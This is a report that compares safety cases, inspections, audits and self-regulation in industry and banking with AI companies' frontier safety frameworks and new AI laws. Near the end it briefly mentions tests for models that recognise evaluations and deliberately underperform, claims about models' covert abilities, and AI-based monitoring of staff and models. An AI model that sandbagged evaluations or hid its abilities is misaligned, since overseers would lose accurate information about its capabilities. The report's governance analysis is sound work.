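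### The argument for safety cases

These failures do not show that companies would be safer without written safety cases. A company that only has to follow detailed rules can meet each one without asking how its hazards might combine. To write a good safety case, a company has to explain how a disaster could happen and why its protections would work. Other people can then challenge a particular assumption, such as the four-second response, which is much harder to do when the assumption exists only in an engineer's head.

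Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who sat on the Baker panel, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This criticism also applies to AI companies' reports on the risks of their own models. Leveson argues that engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe, and that there is little evidence comparing safety cases with other kinds of regulation.

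Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming from the start that the system is safe. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written with the close involvement of the people who operate the equipment. These changes would address the problems with the Nimrod document, but a short document written by insiders can still contain their mistaken assumptions.

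### Offshore safety after Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea. On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. The platform had a written permit system to prevent this kind of mistake, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) found that staff knowingly disregarded it.

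Consultants had warned Occidental, the operator of Piper Alpha, that the platform might not survive a long gas fire, but managers thought such a fire was too unlikely to act on the warning. Cullen recommended that operators write safety cases because the existing rules covered individual pieces of equipment rather than whole platforms. Regulations introduced in 1992 required operators to show how they would control major hazards and provide a refuge and a means of escape. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over offshore regulation, had to accept the safety case before a platform could operate.

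No explosion comparable to Piper Alpha occurred on a British platform in the 30 years after the regulations took effect in 1993. This is encouraging, but such disasters were already rare. If the old rate was one every 20 years, the expected number in 30 years would be 1.5, and the chance of none would be about 22 per cent even if nothing had improved (e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22). The old rate is a guess, because Piper Alpha was the only British platform disaster on that scale.

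Leaks of oil and gas are more common, so they provide better statistical evidence. Reported leaks have fallen substantially since the 1990s, which suggests that platforms became safer. But the HSE's leak database began only in October 1992, so it cannot show how quickly leaks were falling before the regulations. Companies had also started installing better emergency valves on their pipelines after Piper Alpha, before the new rules. Every British platform had to have a safety case, so there was no similar group without one for a difference-in-differences comparison. The evidence is consistent with a benefit from safety cases, but it cannot separate their effect from the effects of new equipment, a new regulator and the shock of the disaster itself.

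An accepted safety case also did not ensure that a platform was in good condition. Between 2004 and 2007, the HSE sent inspectors to test equipment on nearly 100 offshore installations whose operators already had accepted safety cases. The inspectors found widespread problems with maintenance, including on systems that workers would depend on in an emergency.

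## Outside inspection and enforcement

An inspector who visits a site can find problems that its safety documents leave out. Injuries fell by about 9 per cent at randomly chosen firms that California's inspectors visited, although one analysis of a larger national programme found a fall of only 3 or 4 per cent. Checks that companies run or pay for themselves have a worse record. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary US programme did not cut pollution faster than others, and auditors in India often reported illegal pollution as legal when the polluting plant was paying them. Most of this research measures common harms, such as injuries and pollution, and very little measures disasters.

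### Random inspections in California

Regulators often inspect workplaces that have just had an unusually high number of injuries, which would probably fall even without an inspection. California avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms between 1996 and 2006. Each comparison firm had a single site and at least ten employees, had gone two years without an inspection, and was in the same industry and region as an inspected firm. The researchers used difference-in-differences and counted injuries from workers' compensation claims.

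Inspections reduced the number of injuries by 9.5 per cent and their total cost by 26 per cent. If both estimates are right, the average cost of an injury fell by about 18 per cent (0.74 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.82), so inspections may have prevented a larger share of expensive injuries than of cheaper ones. But a few very large claims can greatly change the total cost, which makes the 26 per cent estimate less certain.

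To find out whether inspections destroyed jobs, Levine and co-authors also compared employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings and how often firms disappeared from business databases. They found no effect on any, though a study of this size could miss a small one. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That figure extends the results from 409 Californian firms to a much larger group, and later national evidence gives some reason to doubt it.

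The study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which firms California had selected, but not the full list it had selected them from, so they had to find their own comparison firms. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected firms, which could then end up in the comparison group. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as "moderate" for these reasons. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

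### The national lottery

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has also used a lottery to choose which of the most dangerous US workplaces to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied 13,251 workplaces that were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. This time they knew which workplaces were selected and which were not. They counted injuries that caused an employee to miss work.

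*A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that funded the work, reports that these injuries fell by 3 per cent at the selected workplaces over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of them, so an actual inspection reduced injuries by about 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.07), which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Inspections again had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

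The 3 per cent figure probably understates the effect, because OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the comparison group within the next three years. This left a gap in inspection rates of 56 percentage points, and dividing 3 per cent by 0.56 gives about 5.4 per cent. The correction is rough because most of the inspections in the comparison group happened later.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later analysis of the same programme, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. The longer period may explain part of the difference from the earlier estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so by these two estimates each prevented injury cost the government roughly $1,400 to $4,250, not counting what employers spent on repairs. The 2023 paper also found that OSHA could have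 prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections were likely to help most. Choosing those likely to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well.

### Rules that require companies to write a plan

Governments can also require companies to plan how they will reduce a risk, without telling them which measures to take or how far to reduce it. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* gave this approach its name. Britain's offshore safety cases are one example.

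Fourteen US states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, requiring manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without these rules. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change production to create less waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted their programmes and also finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

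This is encouraging, because the rules did not require any particular reduction. But states chose whether to adopt them, and those that did may have been stricter about pollution in other ways. Plants also reported their own releases, so part of the fall could reflect changes in how they estimated them.

It is harder to tell whether mandatory planning prevents disasters, because they are much rarer than toxic waste releases. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* concludes that claims about the merits of different kinds of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking.

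### Voluntary certificates

A company can also pay an outside body to certify that its management system meets a standard, such as ISO 14001 for environmental management. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites studies by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), which found that facilities with this certificate improved their environmental performance.

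Such results may partly reflect selection. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that Mexican plants were more likely to get a "Clean Industry" certificate if they could comply with environmental rules cheaply. But regulators seem to have used the certificate to decide where to send inspectors, so voluntary certification can reduce pollution at uncertified plants even if it changes little at certified ones.

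These studies are about pollution, and a certificate for safety management might work differently. The best evidence on safety comes from the US chemical industry, whose trade association required its members to get outside certification.

### The chemical industry regulates itself

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the US chemical industry was already worsening, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to join.

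Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not say how much a company should reduce its pollution. A company could meet one requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association that ran the programme described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

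King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and industry. Companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than others to begin with, and they improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the programme had no significant effect. This test relies on the companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a benefit. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully.

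Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so falling emissions at member companies were not evidence that Responsible Care worked. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, but without figures for similar companies outside the programme, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to Responsible Care.

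*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. The method relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole. If local regulators force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work, but the New Jersey rules do not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Pressure on a company's other plants can therefore serve as an instrumental variable for a plant's membership.

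Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Average pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year, so this increase would offset almost four years of reductions. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution per employee, although several variations of the analysis showed air pollution rising by 7 to 9 per cent. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

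The programme may still have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen" by making it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

### Did it prevent accidents?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. These are much closer to serious failures than most of the harms in this research. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show 304 such accidents from 1988 to 2001. In an average year, 1.59 per cent of member plants and 1.12 per cent of other plants had one.

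After adjusting for selection, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant. The estimate also implies that 4.3 per cent of member plants would have had an accident each year without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. Members may run more dangerous plants, but a gap that large is hard to believe.

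The published version, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), also matches members with similar non-members. This method gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be about 29 per cent of the 2.25 expected without the programme (1.59 + 0.66). This estimate is more plausible, but matching cannot account for differences missing from the data.

Companies may have had better reasons to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents expose a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and that managers can reduce accidents partly by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals. Responsible Care may therefore have worked where companies already had an interest in doing what it required.

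### Adding an outside certifier

Members' own assessments did not satisfy critics. In 1992 a campaign group asked 192 Responsible Care facilities nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but these did not check whether a company was breaking the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

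From 2005, members had to have an independent certifier examine their management systems every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data from 821 plants to compare members with other companies before and after the change, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

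A real benefit could be too small for these studies to detect, especially for accidents, which are rare. Li and co-authors suggested in 2014 that companies may already have had enough reason to prevent accidents. They also found no significant benefit from Responsible Care membership itself between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme's early effect on accidents had faded, or other companies had caught up, or the early effect was never real.

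Decoupling is another possible explanation, since certifiers checked management systems rather than results. Companies may also be paying the certifiers, because members could choose a certificate based on ISO 14001, a standard under which companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Who pays the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were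 probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, without warning the plants.
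- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The problem was worse for particulates (soot and dust), with auditors reporting 7 per cent of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

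An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Higher pay is unlikely to be enough by itself. The new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the average price under the old system, but doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. Until someone checked the readings, an auditor who took the higher fee and invented them would have made more money than one who did the work properly. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year improved reporting further,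 though this evidence did not come from random assignment.

### When banks lost supervision

Another way to study oversight is to see what happens when governments reduce it. In May 2018 the United States raised the asset threshold for its toughest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Banks below the new threshold could avoid requirements such as running regular stress tests, meeting liquidity rules and having a chief risk officer, although regulators could keep some of these rules for banks above $100 billion.

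*Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, by Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, compared 20 banks that benefited from the change with 71 smaller ones that did not, from 2015 to early 2020. It mainly measured risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily than safer ones. After the change, these assets grew about 2 percentage points faster per quarter at the 20 banks than they otherwise would have, a large increase given that the sample's average growth rate was about 2.5 per cent a quarter.

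Risk-weighted assets can grow because a bank makes more ordinary loans, which does not necessarily make it more likely to fail. But the 20 banks' capital also fell relative to their risk-weighted assets, and by one measure they moved closer to insolvency. The evidence on bad loans was weaker. Risk-weighted assets also leave out interest-rate risk, the main danger at Silicon Valley Bank, because long-term government bonds count as very safe.

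The increase in risk was smaller at banks with better corporate governance ratings, which suggests that good internal controls can partly make up for weaker supervision. But with only 20 affected banks, this comparison is uncertain. The law changed both the rules and how closely supervisors watched, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a case that comes closer to isolating the effect of supervision. In 1983 a regional supervisor of savings and loan institutions, which mainly made mortgage loans, moved its office to Texas. According to a summary by Chronopoulos and co-authors, institutions that received less supervisory attention because of the move made riskier loans, grew faster and held less capital. The move had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, so this is fairly good evidence that supervision had restrained them.

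### Access, penalties and pay

An outside check gives a company a reason to fix a problem if the expected penalty is larger than the cost of fixing it:

Expected penalty = chance of a visit × chance that the inspector finds and reports the problem × size of the penalty

Suppose that fixing a fault costs $50,000 and the fine for leaving it is $200,000. If inspectors visit half of the sites and report 60 per cent of the faults there, the expected fine is 0.5 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $60,000, so the repair costs less than the expected fine. If the company pays the inspector, who then reports only one in five of the faults found, the expected fine falls to $12,000, and the company saves money by ignoring the fault even though the law and the fine are the same.

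| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | Penalty available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace inspections | The government | Fines | Fewer injuries |
| Gujarat audits, old system | The plant | Fines or closure | Many false reports |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Random assignment and a central fund | Fines or closure | More honest reports, less pollution |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No independent auditor | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | No fall in pollution, possibly fewer accidents |
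| Responsible Care from 2005 | The company, under ISO 14001 | Expulsion | No detectable further benefit |

The programmes differ in too many ways for the table to show which feature matters most. But Gujarat's regulator could already close a plant under the old system, and that power did not make the audits honest. Access to information is not enough either, because JPMorgan's regulator received reports in 2012 that the bank was breaking its risk limits but was concentrating on other parts of the bank.

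Self-regulation may work better when a government can punish the companies that ignore it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects US nuclear plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees (1994) argues that the threat of government punishment explains why self-regulation succeeded in the nuclear industry. This is plausible, but Rees studied one industry in which nearly every company takes part, so there is no obvious comparison group.

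### From injuries to disasters

Of these studies, only those on chemical industry accidents counted events close to serious failures, and most of those events were probably much smaller than the Texas City explosion. The OSHA studies counted injuries, and the studies of Gujarat, state planning rules and certificates measured pollution. The bank studies measured how much risk banks took, not how many failed.

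Outside checks might also reduce disasters if disasters and common injuries have the same causes. An inspector who makes a company repair its equipment could prevent both a broken arm and an explosion. But the Texas City refinery had a very low injury rate before it exploded, and an inspector who concentrates on common injuries might miss the conditions that lead to a disaster. OSHA's lottery used past injury rates to decide which workplaces to include, so a refinery like Texas City might not have qualified.

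Larger studies of the same kind would not easily settle this, because disasters are rare. If a plant had one every 10,000 years on average, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's 23,780 plant-years of data would be expected to include about 2.4 disasters, or about 1.2 if inspections halved the risk.

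## What AI companies' safety frameworks require

The leading AI companies promise to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Executives or internal committees decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors see some of the evidence, but none of the three main frameworks lets them stop a release. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now make some of these promises legally binding, though the companies still write most of the content of their frameworks.

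METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Twelve developers have published one, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The three most developed are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

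### One threshold in three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic sets its first threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The policy includes no particular test or score, because Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff weigh the evidence and publish their reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

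For models past this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. The protections include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), controls on which trusted users can bypass them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. Anthropic also has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

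Google's equivalent is a "critical capability level". A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google tests each new frontier model before its first general release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if new abilities could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google has to assess the danger and prepare a response. If it decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low. But banks also ended breaches by raising their limits, and an outsider would need to see the test results to know whether Google's original threshold was too low.

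At the critical level, Google's staff must write a safety case, and an internal body must accept it before a general release. Google recommends stronger protection of the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It can accept weaker security if this matches what other developers use for similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. The safeguards against misuse are required only for releases outside the company.

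Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows the kind of evidence involved. Its section on these weapons covers possible attacks, the results for each threshold, testing by outsiders, and whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development.

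OpenAI's staff present their evidence to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then make the decision and can override the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse their decision.

In September 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

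### Compared with what?

How much help a model gives depends on what it is compared with. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI, but when deciding whether to release the model, it can also consider what other companies' models already offer.

The estimated effect of a new model depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon without AI, a 4 per cent chance with existing models and a 5 per cent chance with a new one. The new model makes the chance five times as high as it would be without AI, but a quarter higher than with existing models. The second comparison is the right one for estimating the effect of this release alone. But if five companies each add one percentage point, the chance rises from 1 to 6 per cent, even though each company can fairly call its own contribution small.

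Anthropic now similarly argues that if careful companies stopped, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Because of its concern about competitors, Anthropic does not promise to meet every such recommendation alone.

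Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a clear lead in building models that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until it matches their safeguards. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. The reasoning about competitors is coherent, but these conditions make it hard for outsiders to predict when the company would delay.

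### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's most demanding threshold covers models that automate AI research. A company could then develop other dangerous abilities faster than it could build safeguards against them. The company crosses this threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at double its earlier rate, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

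Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, together equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. The threshold would therefore require roughly an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because progress also depends on computing power.

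Past this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

Google sets two levels for AI that speeds up AI development. The first is a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, though Google doesn't quantify "substantially". The second is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends stronger security at each level, but says the whole industry must adopt the highest standard. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though some parts of the work were becoming automated.

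Anthropic's threshold leaves a lot of room for judgement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company told US financial regulators on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because one concerns the company's progress and the other a single model. But crossing such a threshold can depend on a forecast, whereas a bank exceeds a trading limit when its current measured risk is too high.

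### The parts of an ordinary risk framework

The three frameworks contain most of the parts that a bank or refinery would have, but give them different amounts of power.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, which only advises | No named officer |
| Board oversight | Board receives Risk Reports and approves some | Board can reverse decisions | Unnamed corporate bodies review framework changes |
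| Limits | Capability thresholds, mostly without test scores | High and Critical levels | Critical levels, with alert thresholds below |
| Approval before release | Responsible Scaling Officer; the chief executive joins in approving Risk Reports | Company leaders | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedures; review of some Risk Reports | Pilot with four organisations | Outside testing and advice where Google considers it appropriate |

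When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards or make an argument. The threshold is not quite a risk limit, because it mostly does not restrict how capable a model can become. It works more like a rule that loans above a certain size need extra checks, and its effect depends heavily on who does the checking.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and release decisions and reviews major contracts. The officer and the chief executive make the final judgement on each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between them. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that selects some of the company's directors. The report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if its case relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models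 already pose. On paper, this officer has more authority than OpenAI's advisory group. The evidence from banks suggests that a risk officer's authority matters more than the title.

Google gives the least detail. Its one-paragraph governance section refers to clearly defined responsibilities but doesn't say what they are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes the added thresholds and security but calls the governance section thin. It says the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

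None of the documents guarantees that the people assessing risk are independent of those who want to release the model. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were to move from Google DeepMind to Google's public policy unit in September 2026. This separates them from the developers, but puts them in a unit that has its own reasons to make the company look good to governments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

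### Who outside sees the evidence?

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some parts removed, but at least 200 employees can read the full version. The August report resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) divides the argument into eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Readers can challenge each claim separately, although outside readers may not see all the evidence for it.

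Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but they cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. This makes them more independent than the auditors whom polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid. But the reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. A critical review would usually come too late to affect the decision it covers, though it could embarrass the company or change its next decision.

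Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. The review does not cover whether the decisions were good, a weakness it shares with certificates for chemical companies' management systems.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This access could reveal problems that a finished report leaves out, but the assessors do not decide whether OpenAI releases a model.

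Google's framework has no general requirement for outside review of its decisions. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unaddressed risk to the public, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

### Grading the frameworks

Researchers have scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, the median was 18 per cent and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. The researchers found that companies' commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

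A company that combined the best practices already in use at the twelve companies would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No company yet does what is required to earn the other 46 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used public documents and, for five of the companies, answers to a survey.

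| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Meta's framework gives more detail than before on how the company identifies risks and how its models might cause harm, but the institute recommends adding a way to audit the framework. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to the decision to release a model, so a breach may produce a warning without requiring anyone to act on it.

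The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only the average of their grades, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The overall grade also partly reflects a company's relations with the institute, because the indicators include answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Neither indicator is in the area that covers safety frameworks. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover Anthropic's July revision.

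Both exercises grade frameworks mainly by what companies have written and disclosed. The index also counts safety tests and past incidents in its section on current harms, but it does not test whether better frameworks lead to fewer serious failures. The two exercises also grade similar features, so the fact that both rank Anthropic's framework first is not independent evidence that it is the safest company. Good ratings for enterprise risk management likewise did not protect financial firms' shareholders in the 2008 crash.

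### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, secures its model weights and uses outside assessors. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

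New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, and the act now has similar requirements. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only that chapter.

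| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written documents | Public framework and model reports | Public framework | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office |
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Outside assessment | Not required, but companies must disclose its role | Not required | Usually required under the code, with exceptions |
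| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The two state laws are management-based regulation, like the planning rules that seem to have reduced toxic waste. But requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also rewards vague writing. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to delay a release if a model passes a particular test.

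Companies can also separate their legal duties from their broader promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework still covers its overall approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with California's law in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Regulators may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary document.

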